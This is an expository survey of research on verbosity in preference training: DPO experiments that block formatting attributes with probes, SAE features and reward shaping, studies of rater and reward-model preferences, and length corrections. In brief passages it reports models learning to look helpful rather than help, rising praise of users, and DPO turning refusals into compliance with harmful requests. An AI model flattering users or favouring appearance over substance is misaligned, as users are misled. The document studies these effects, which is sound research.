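This correction is rough. It removes every tendency common to the whole dataset, including a real preference for bold type on all topics, and it leaves in the effect of length on any topic where chosen answers are unusually long. Goodfire's published data viewer partly addresses the length problem, because its default ranking also subtracts each topic's average difference across all clusters. The 1% threshold might also miss short components, such as a brief closing offer in a long answer, because a feature active on three tokens passes the threshold in a 100-token answer but not in a 500-token one.

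To check the predictions, the researchers had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much each cluster's activity changed. The global method, which looks at answers across the dataset, explained 90% of the variation in these changes. A prompt-specific method, which predicts how answers to one kind of prompt will change, explained 58%. The researchers think the second figure is lower because many of its prompt groups are tiny, often about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

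An R² of 0.9 is strong, though length could have inflated it. If chosen answers were longer and DPO made the model's own answers longer, many features would have risen in both measurements. Sun, Conmy and Engels provide some independent support for the general approach. Without training Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, they predicted how DPO would change its values. They compared the activation differences between chosen and rejected answers with a direction for each value.

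The global method identified formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone as widespread differences between chosen and rejected answers. The researchers then tried to control the formatting.

### Blocking one kind of formatting at a time

The five attributes in the experiment are bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules (lines that divide an answer into sections) and tables. The researchers used five methods to try to keep the model from learning an attribute. They repeated the DPO stage many times, targeting one attribute each time, and then measured all five attributes.

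| Method | Change to DPO | How it locates the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Example filtering | Leaves out whole pairs that contain the attribute | String search |
| Token filtering | Leaves out only the tokens flagged as the attribute | Difference in averages, linear probe, attention probe or SAE feature |
| Reward shaping | Reduces the credit a pair gives for the attribute | The same four tools |
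| Activation steering | Adds the attribute to the activations during training | Difference in averages, linear probe, SAE feature or a small trained module |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a request for the attribute to the prompt during training | String search |

An attention probe is a detector that also takes earlier tokens into account. To build the probes and average-difference directions, the researchers generated 1,680 prompts for each attribute. Each prompt had one answer with the attribute and one without it.

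Reward shaping starts from the idea that a preference for an answer is partly a preference for its style. Let r be the reward implied by the preference labels, and let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows the attribute. The researchers want the model to learn from

r′ = r − λs

where λ sets how much to subtract. With DPO, they put the score into the formula itself. Write M for the part of that formula in square brackets, the model's progress towards favouring the chosen answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻. The quantity to minimize becomes

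−log σ( βM + λ[s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)] )

The score is added here so that, when the chosen answer has more bold type, the expression inside σ starts out larger and the model has less left to learn from the pair.

Each pair pushes the model in proportion to 1 minus σ of that expression. M is 0 at the start of training, so this factor is 0.5 for an ordinary pair. It falls to 0.12 if the chosen answer's extra bold type makes the added term 2, and rises to 0.88 if the rejected answer has the extra bold type, which makes the term −2.

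Activation steering and inoculation prompting both aim to keep the model from learning to use bold heavily by encouraging bold during training. The researchers either push the activations towards bold type or add an instruction to use it heavily. This makes bold likely already, so training needs to change the model less to produce it. After training, the researchers remove the push or the instruction. Their instructions also told the model to add no other formatting, which could have affected what it learned about the other four attributes.

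The best way to filter out a behaviour depends partly on how concentrated it is. In a validation test, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the training answers, and the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including on unrelated subjects. Removing individual tokens suits a habit made up of particular words, but it did worse than the other methods on diffuse habits such as formality. Formatting is also easy to trace to particular tokens, while elaboration would probably be much harder to filter this way.

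### What happened to the other attributes

The researchers had each model answer questions from a suite of tests, mainly in mathematics, science and logic. They then recorded the share of answers containing each attribute and expressed the result as recovery:

recovery = (rate after ordinary DPO − rate after modified DPO) / (rate after ordinary DPO − rate before DPO)

If 20% of answers contain bold type before DPO and 60% after it, a method that lowers the rate to 30% has a recovery of 75%. A recovery above 100% means the model uses bold type in fewer answers than it did before DPO.

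Token filtering and reward shaping worked best. At their most effective, they returned formatting to about its earlier level, generally with little loss of test accuracy. Ordinary DPO had raised Llama's accuracy from 40.4% to 43.4%, so the model apparently didn't need the extra formatting for most of that improvement.

With most methods, blocking one attribute also strongly reduced the others. The researchers point in particular to the linear probes, which acted more like general style detectors than detectors of the one attribute each was trained to find. Filtering out the tokens a probe flagged reduced the other attributes too, even though each probe's training data included one other attribute as a counterexample, such as em dashes for the bold probe.

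SAE features were more selective in both token filtering and reward shaping, but they reduced formatting less overall. The researchers attribute both results to feature splitting. For example, the single feature they used for bold type might respond to bold in one markup language but not in another.

The weaker effect makes the selectivity harder to judge. Suppose one method has 90% recovery on its target and 60% on the other attributes, while a second has 30% and 20%. The second has smaller side effects, but both methods move the other attributes two-thirds as much as the target. The SAE results are good evidence for separate habits only to the extent that this ratio falls too.

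The detectors also varied widely in quality. The table gives their F1 scores on new examples. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that belong to the attribute with the share of the attribute's tokens that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attribute | Difference in averages | Linear probe used in DPO | Linear probe trained on token labels, not used in DPO | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
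| Bold | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Em dash | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Emoji | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Horizontal rule | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Table | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The linear probe that the researchers did not use in DPO located bold type and tables much better than the one they did use. A single direction can therefore distinguish each attribute from plain text fairly well, and some of the off-target effect may come from the choice of probe rather than from how the model represents style. But the scores only compare formatted answers with neutral ones, so even a perfect score would not show that a detector for bold type ignores tables.

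### Shared habit or shared training pairs?

Even if the model represents bold type and tables entirely separately, blocking one could reduce the other if both appear in the same training pairs. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the chosen answer adds bold type in 60 and a table in 20, including 15 where it adds both. Leaving out the 60 pairs that add bold type would also remove 15 of the 20 that add a table.

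Reward shaping has the same weakness. It scales down the influence of the whole pair, so tables and bold type in the chosen answer lose the same proportion of their influence.

In one preference pair from Dolci, a single label covers several attributes. The prompt asks which of several datasets would suit a research idea, and the rejected answer is the single word "coco". The chosen answer restates the research idea, names the same dataset in bold, and adds a heading and a bulleted justification. A model trained on this pair learns from restatement, elaboration and three kinds of formatting at once. The researchers chose the example to illustrate something else, so it is weak evidence of how common such pairs are. Since the data are public, counting how often the five attributes occur together would be an easy first check.

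Token filtering is a better test because it can remove bold type and leave the table next to it. If an exact filter for bold type still reduced tables, the fact that both appear in the same pairs would not be enough to explain the reduction. The attention probe was nearly exact for three of the attributes, and the researchers report strong off-target effects in general, without making an exception for this probe. The linear probe cannot settle the question because it seems to have flagged other attributes along with its target.

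When a probe trained on one kind of formatting responds to others, the activations for those kinds probably have something in common. But the synthetic training examples may also have contributed to this probe's poor selectivity. The filters checked whether each answer contained the target attribute, so an answer written to demonstrate bold type could also have contained headings and lists.

Web links provide better evidence that a habit can grow without direct reward. DPO raised the number of broken links from 37 to 412 in answers to 100 prompts on sensitive topics. After a second DPO run that left out 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers matched a search for web addresses, the model still produced 354 broken links. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the pairs that rewarded links directly.

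Goodfire concludes that the model learned to look helpful rather than how to help. A general push towards thorough, authoritative-looking answers could be a shared factor, and would explain why links increased after the filtering. But longer answers would also have more room for links. The fine-tuning data may also have taught the model to provide links, and DPO could then have strengthened the habit through related examples. Goodfire gives that explanation for an odd genre of fan fiction that also survived filtering.

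Two other explanations for the formatting results do not require a shared representation. A language model tends to continue in the style it has begun, so less bold type early in an answer could lead to fewer tables later. The researchers also counted answers that contained an attribute at least once, so a method that shortened answers could have lowered all five rates together. Rates per 100 words and comparisons at equal length would help test the second explanation.

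A cleaner experiment would use a script to remove the bold type from both answers in every pair, leave the words and tables unchanged, and repeat DPO. If tables increased less than before, the tables in the pairs could not explain the difference, because the pairs would still favour tables just as much. Formatting suits this experiment unusually well because bold type can be removed without changing any words.

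The researchers describe style as a hierarchy. A general assistant-like style includes Markdown formatting, which in turn includes tables, bold type and other attributes. This layered version of the shared-factor hypothesis fits the results better than either a single axis or fully independent attributes. If there were only a single axis, it would be hard to explain why SAE features were more selective, unless that was only because they had weaker effects. If the attributes were fully independent, all of the off-target effects would have to come from the training pairs, imperfect detectors and changes in length. That is possible, but less likely because the links persisted after filtering.

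### Praise, hedges and disclaimers

The study has smaller results on three other components of verbosity, but it did not measure restatement or total length.

To measure praise, the researchers wrote 100 physics prompts containing nonsensical equations and had another model rate how much each answer praised the user's question. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after it. The strongest reward shaping lowered it to 1.80, but the drop was not statistically reliable. DPO made little difference on broader tests of sycophancy. This suggests that preference training can add filler on one kind of question without making the model more flattering everywhere.

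The evidence on hedging consists of sample answers. The researchers planted several habits by rewriting about 5% of the training data. These included excessive hedging and a reluctance to take positions, which also produced stacked hedges. When a user asked for an estimate about the job of data-entry clerk, the model with the planted reluctance began with several hedges. With reward shaping, it gave salary figures without the hedges, but it still used bold headings and lists and added several links. In this answer, at least, formatting did not decrease along with hedging.

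Fewer hedges did not guarantee a better answer. One user asked for a legal reference about forged testimony from doctors and the prohibition of marijuana. The model with planted hedging suggested a 1944 report on cannabis, with many qualifications. After reward shaping against hedging, the model named "United States v. Dudley and Stephens", a garbled name for a nineteenth-century English case about cannibalism at sea.

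A caveat may sometimes take the place of a refusal. DPO raised Llama's average rate of harmful responses across several safety tests from 15.7% to 21.7%. In one sample, the model refused an unsafe request before DPO but largely complied afterwards, adding disclaimers. The researchers did not count disclaimers, so this sample may not be typical. Using a refusal direction in reward shaping reversed the loss of refusals and cut harmful responses to 4.0%, but it also reduced the model's compliance with harmless requests in one test from 98.8% to 84.4%.

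## Which components do raters and reward models favour?

A preference label covers a whole answer, so a single label can't show which component the judge favoured. Researchers can look for patterns across thousands of labels, or rewrite an answer to change only one component. Results from both methods suggest that people and reward models favour some components of verbosity, especially formatting, and penalize others, especially hedges that replace an answer. This evidence concerns text and reward scores, not an assistant's activations.

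### Finding patterns in human choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven collections of preference labels. They include Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, and HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people discussed questions about values with language models. In the Reddit data, people wrote the answers and upvotes serve as the labels. The other two are PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 models. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems.

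The researchers turned each answer into a text embedding, subtracted one embedding in each pair from the other, and trained an SAE on the differences. The SAE had only 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any pair. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means answer B does. A language model described each feature after reading five pairs with high values. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature significantly better than chance.

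For each remaining feature z, they fitted

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where ℓ is the difference in word count and σ converts the sum into a probability. The term γℓ matters because answers with headings are often longer, and without it a feature for headings would get credit for length. Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate: how much more often A wins when it has more of the feature than when B does, at the same length. They also shuffled the order of the answers. An effect of +19 percentage points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins roughly 59.5% of the time, and its rival 40.5%.

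The features predicted people's choices fairly well for such a short list, with about two-thirds of a fine-tuned reward model's advantage over chance. But the figure was 93% on Chatbot Arena and only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the HH-RLHF features leave out most of what a reward model can learn from those labels.

### What raters preferred at equal length

The table lists the features closest to the components of verbosity, with effects in percentage points.

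| Component | Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| Formatting | Tulu 3 | Has a clear structure, such as lists or steps | +27 |
| Formatting | Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 |
| Hedging | HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
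| Hedging | PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Hedging | Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Hedging and caveats | Chatbot Arena | Uses disclaimers, hypotheticals and other noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Caveats | Tulu 3 | Mentions being an AI and what it can or can't do | −20 |
| Filler | HH-RLHF | Ends with a generic question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
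| Elaboration | Reddit | Gives a long, detailed explanation or an anecdote | +29 |

Formatting has the clearest effect. On Community Alignment, an answer in paragraphs won only about 26% of the time against an answer with lists, after adjusting for length. On Chatbot Arena, however, answers without lists or multiple options gained 6 points, so voters there may prefer headings and bold type to lists of options. Only 7 of the 22 Arena features were statistically significant, though, and an effect of this size could be noise.

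The effect of hedging seems to depend on whether the user still gets an answer. The HH-RLHF and PRISM features contrast uncertainty with a direct answer, so the penalty may be for leaving the question unanswered rather than for the hedge. In the Community Alignment feature, the answer still gives conditional advice, and the effect is close to zero. PRISM raters also marked answers down by 8 points for asserting definitive opinions. Many of their conversations were about contested topics such as abortion and religion, where users may have wanted a balanced answer.

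The Arena feature with a 21-point penalty combines disclaimers with hypotheticals and claims attributed to other people, so it doesn't show how much of the penalty comes from safety caveats and how much from hedges. The evidence on disclaimers about being an AI is more specific. They carried a 20-point penalty in the Tulu 3 data, and PRISM answers that didn't mention being an AI gained 8 points.

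The evidence on filler is mixed. HH-RLHF raters favoured a closing question, but Arena has two features for answers without filler. Answers that omitted pleasantries and self-referential comments gained 5 points, while those without commentary, reframing or small talk lost 6. None of the described features concerns restating the user's question.

The figures for elaboration are the hardest to trust. On Reddit, long and detailed explanations gained 29 points, and concise advice without extra elaboration gained 31. The regression holds length constant when estimating both effects, but long explanations and concise ones rarely have the same number of words. The estimates therefore rely heavily on the assumption that each extra word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount.

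All these effects are correlations, and they can be misleading because the regressions adjust for length but not for other features. For example, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost 34 points on Community Alignment, although about three-quarters of its raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the answers, they found unrequested sustainability advice, such as a recommendation of renewable-powered hosting for someone building a first website. Disclaimers could likewise lose votes because the answers containing them are less helpful in other ways.

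### Raters who disagree

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 12 broader features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several features made an answer more preferred in some datasets and less preferred in others. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt on HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM raters disliked it more than any other feature tested. In separate analyses of each dataset, a definitive answer gained 8 points on Reddit, whereas definitive opinions lost 8 on PRISM. Structured formatting had a more consistent effect, and the researchers name it and a direct answer to the question as the two features that predicted preference across datasets.

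Agreement between datasets can still hide disagreement between people. Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could let the effect of a feature vary from rater to rater:

βₐ ~ N(β, τ²)

The effect βₐ for each rater a varies around an average β with standard deviation τ. Raters differed most on paragraphs versus lists. For paragraphs instead of lists, β was −0.37 and τ was 0.42, while the next-largest τ was 0.22. Zero is 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so if the effects are normally distributed, about 19% of raters should prefer paragraphs, close to the 18% that Movva and colleagues report. The preference also varied with raters' age, gender and education.

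If most raters like lists, a reward model that gives each answer one score will favour lists for everyone, including the fifth or so of users who would rather read prose. Movva and colleagues adjusted the preference for lists to fit individual raters, using 16 conversations from each, and this slightly improved predictions of each rater's other choices.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

Controlled rewrites can separate a feature from most of what normally accompanies it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way: length, structure (meaning lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They define vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. An answer can be vague in this sense without hedging, since it can state every broad claim with full confidence.

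For each question, GPT-4o first wrote an ordinary answer. It then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only the two rewrites. If GPT-4o also smooths the wording when it rewrites, both versions should be smoother, so the smoothing should have little effect on the comparison.

They made 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models of between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, called Skywork. They used two measures:

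- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority.

People and a reward model can have the same skew and still disagree. If each chooses the longer answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both have a skew of 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

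The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favour it overall, but they chose it far more often than people did. Miscalibration was lowest for structure, at about 15% (12.6% elsewhere in the paper), and above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

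The low figure for structure is less impressive than it looks. If people and reward models each chose lists 89.5% of the time but made their choices independently, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs:

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 0.19

Most of their agreement therefore comes from a shared preference for lists, and little from agreement about which answers need one. The same calculation for jargon gives 49%, and actual miscalibration was above 50%, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon.

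Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by reward models and by people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the difference in sign matters more. On average, people slightly disliked the features that the reward models favoured, with structure as the main exception.

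The training data may explain part of this. The researchers examined 2,500 Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4%of the time. Reward models could have learned from these imbalances to treat structure and jargon as signs of quality.

The rewrites did not isolate every feature cleanly. In the paper's example for length, a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. That is elaboration with some jargon, and it says little about filler. The example of a vague answer sets out its broad claims under a series of topic labels, so reward models may have liked its structure rather than its vagueness. (For structure, the appendix prints the wrong instruction for the second rewrite, probably a copying error.)

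People's judgments of length were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The score for length was 71.9%, which means that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the usable pairs. For vagueness, all three judges agreed on about 57%, but those judges were three of the paper's authors.

Three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

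### Retraining a reward model against one feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues next tried to correct the reward models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. Further training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs should teach a reward model that the feature doesn't make an answer better. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

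| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people did not clearly improve. They may have started to penalise long answers more in general, including those whose extra detail people wanted. For structure, the models already chose lists about as often as people did, so pushing them away from lists probably reduced agreement.

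Training against length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the skew for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the 33.7% for people. Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by only about 0.9%. The published comparisons measure each feature after training against that feature, either alone or as part of the group of three. Measuring all five features after training against length alone would show whether a reward model treats length and structure separately.

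### Formatting features inside reward models

A reward model is itself a language model with a different output, so researchers can train or reuse SAEs on its activations. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for features that respond to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and compared the features active in each. They ranked the features by how strongly and consistently each responded to Markdown, and kept the top ten. The highest-ranked features responded to specific markup, such as list markers, headings, code blocks or the asterisks that mark bold type.

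Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3 of a 32-layer network, where one would expect a model to represent the symbols in the text. This is good evidence that reward models have separate features for separate kinds of markup. It doesn't rule out a shared preference, because later layers could combine these features into a single measure of how well an answer is presented.

Sun and colleagues then set the ten features to zero in six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where each question has a better and a worse answer in several styles. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy comparisons, the same style as the worse answer in normal ones, and the plainer style in hard ones. For comparison, they also subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain-text activations. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

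| Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Ten SAE features set to zero | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

Setting the features to zero helped on hard comparisons and did little harm when styles matched. But the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank only from about 42 points to 30, so the ten features account for less than a third of the effect of style on this test. The rest could come from other formatting features or from the length of the more elaborate answers.

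Subtracting the average difference badly damaged the models. Sun and colleagues conclude that a single average direction mixes formatting with signs of quality. That may be right, but they subtracted a difference at each of several layers, and a change at one layer carries forward to the next, so the combined effect could have been far too strong. In two of the models, accuracy fell to about 20% on easy comparisons and rose to about 81% on hard ones, as would happen if the models had started scoring formatted answers lower.

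The same method showed that at least one reward model slightly favoured filler, in this case polite wording that added nothing to the answer. Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to the rejected answers in another test set, and the model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. After they found and removed the features that responded to politeness, accuracy rose to 66.0%.

### Features for doubt, thanks and closing offers

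*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a blog post from about 2024, describes removing SAE features one at a time from a reward model and measuring the change in reward. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on HH-RLHF. A feature for "I don't know" lowered the reward, and removing it raised the reward for one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02. This agrees with the penalty that Movva and colleagues found for uncertainty in the same dataset. Like their result, it is limited evidence about hedging, because "I don't know" normally replaces an answer.

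Filler scored much better. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct statement about the capital of France raised its reward considerably, and so did conceding that the user was right. Removing the relevant features eliminated only part of the gain. Features for repeated text lowered the reward, greatly for exact repeats and slightly for paraphrases. This is the closest evidence on restatement, but the repeated text was apparently the assistant's own earlier answer, not the user's question.

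A comment on the post compares these findings with the training data. Among pairs where only one answer contained "I don't know", people rejected that answer in 230 and preferred it in 165, a modest imbalance. The reward model was weak by current standards, and the researchers looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, so its crude preferences may not appear in newer models.

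Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that computes its score directly from SAE features:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … 

Each fᵢ is the strength of a feature at the last token, and wᵢ is its learned weight, whose sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the reward. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A closing offer might therefore earn reward through a feature whose label doesn't mention it. Such offers also appear at the end of the answer, where the features are measured. The researchers did not test this by deleting the line, and their main examples concern topics such as calculation, insults and harmful advice. *SAFER* (2025) also uses an SAE to find safety features in a reward model,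 but these are not necessarily the features that respond to a safety caveat.

### Correcting the bias towards length

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) defined seven attributes for one experiment with five reward models: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The test of how strong the bias was used 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred the shorter answer. The rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The unedited reward models matched people's choices on only 32.8% of these pairs on average, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. These figures exaggerate the bias somewhat, because the test kept only votes for the shorter answer, and some of those votes were careless.

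Liu and colleagues corrected the models without retraining them. In these models the score is w · h plus a constant, where h is the final activation and w is a list of weights. For each attribute, the researchers found the direction C along which h tends to change when the attribute does. They then edited the weights:

w′ = w − λ [(w · C) / (C · C)] C

When λ is 1, w′ · C is zero, so moving the activation along C no longer changes the reward. The method ranks the attributes by their influence on a new set of answers and combines up to four edits. The edits raised agreement with people on the 1,000 pairs from 32.8% to 50.8%, while two methods that retrained the reward models each reached about 37%. Policies trained with an edited reward also wrote less unnecessary text.

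These separate edits don't show that reward models represent the attributes separately, because Liu and colleagues trained their SAE to give each attribute its own feature. The training penalized any feature that also tracked another attribute. Without the training signal that included this penalty, the features' average correlation with other attributes rose from about 0.08 to 0.31.

The edits may also change the reward for other features. In an invented two-dimensional example, the reward weights are w = (1, 1), the length direction is C = (1, 0) and the formatting direction is F = (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, one unit of formatting adds w · F = 1.4 to the reward. A full edit for length changes the weights to (0, 1), so one unit of formatting then adds only 0.8, a drop of over 40%.

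One comparison in the study suggests that such overlap could matter. When Liu and colleagues edited along the SAE's own direction for each attribute instead of C, a single edit improved agreement on the 1,000 pairs by only 0.4 points, compared with 15.7 with C. They calculated C from ordinary answers, so it includes whatever usually changes along with the attribute. Part of C's benefit may therefore come from correcting several attributes at once.

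The researchers studied hedging using natural differences between answers, without controlled rewrites. Their edit reduces the influence of hedging in either direction, so better accuracy after the edit would not show whether the reward model had favoured or penalized hedging.

### Is the reward for length or for its components?

Length can appear to earn reward even when a reward model gives it no credit at all. Suppose the reward depends only on the amounts of the six components in the text, t₁ to t₆, each with its own value bᵢ:

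R = b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₆t₆

A researcher who plots reward against length L will then find a slope of

slope = Σ bᵢ Cov(tᵢ, L) / Var(L)

Each component's contribution to the measured preference for length is its value multiplied by the amount of it that an extra word typically adds. If 100 extra words typically add four list items worth 0.2 each and one hedge worth −0.3, longer answers gain 0.5 per 100 extra words. A study that measured only length would find a preference for long answers but miss the penalty for hedges.

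The evidence fits a preference for particular components better than a preference for length alone. Raters' preferences, some positive and some negative, remained strong after Movva and colleagues adjusted for word count. Reward models also responded to Markdown when Sun and colleagues held the content fixed. But reward models may still favour length itself to some degree. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, they chose the longer rewrite far more often than people did, though those rewrites added detail as well as words.

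It is clearer for some components than for others whether they raise or lower ratings. Most raters favour formatting, and so do reward models. Noncommittal framing lowers ratings when it replaces an answer, but a mild hedge inside a useful answer may not. Safety caveats probably lower ratings on Chatbot Arena, where voters also penalised refusals by 31 points, but the effect could be different among people seeking medical or legal advice. A good test would be to apply the double rewrite to caveats and hedges separately, replacing each with neutral text of the same length.

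If raters or reward models favour some components of verbosity and penalise others, that would help test the hypothesis that verbosity is a single axis. Under that hypothesis, preference training could not add lists and remove hedges at the same time.

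## Which components does preference training increase most?

Preference training won't necessarily add lists just because a judge likes them, since the components that grow fastest may be the ones a model can change most easily. Measuring this growth requires comparing a model before and after preference training, which researchers have done repeatedly for length, several times for formatting, and hardly at all for the other components.

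### Rewarding nothing but length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of preference training comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO in three settings. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical questions with upvotes, and RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote better and worse replies to order. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

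R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

L is the target length, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT, so a 100-token answer scored 0.64 and a 156-token answer scored 1, whatever they contained. For comparison, the researchers also took eight answers from the untrained starting model and kept the longest. AI judges compared all these answers with the starting model's ordinary ones, on 500 prompts per setting.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
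|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Average tokens, longest of eight | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward in every setting. The WebGPT results don't fit the explanation that the AI judges simply liked longer answers. In that setting, the length-only model wrote about half as much as the model trained with the learned reward and won nearly as often. The longest of eight answers were longer than the length-only model's, but they lost slightly more often than they won.

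Rewarding length therefore seems to have changed what the answers contained. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, leaving more descriptive writing as the easiest way to reach the target. When they removed the penalty on WebGPT, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. The added words were most likely elaboration, but the study did not sort them by type. Repeating the experiment and counting all six components would directly test whether rewarding only length makes them change together.

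They also grouped answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the learned reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total rise occurred within bins, so nearly all came from a shift to longer answers. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

### Training that corrects for length

Singhal and colleagues tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward, but training failed in two of the three settings. Later developers have had more success with length penalties. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a language model into an assistant, lowers the scores of over-long answers only when those scores are positive.

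Another correction is SimPO, a variant of DPO without the frozen starting model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of such methods, give its loss as

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should lead. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 15-token answer gains 0.15. Dividing by length makes both gains 0.01, so long answers no longer have a larger effect merely because they have more tokens.

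Developers don't always keep such corrections. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, found that plain DPO outperformed a length-regularized version, particularly on mathematics and coding. How much preference training lengthens answers today therefore depends on the training method, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to any particular model.

### Bold type and lists before and after training

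The clearest evidence on an individual component is in *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024). They trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs, after deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists. They then tested it on 200 pairs for each kind of formatting, with the answers in each pair differing only in that formatting. The reward model scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of pairs and the list version higher in 51%, so it had almost no bias toward lists.

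They used this reward model and three deliberately biased ones to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 59,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. All four trained models used bold type and lists in a larger share of answers than before.

Lists became more common even though the reward model was nearly neutral towards them. A shared factor could explain this, if rewarding one kind of thoroughness also increases the others. The pair test may also have missed an indirect preference, because deleting the list markers from an answer leaves both versions equally thorough. A reward model could be indifferent to the markers and still favour thorough answers, which tend to contain lists.

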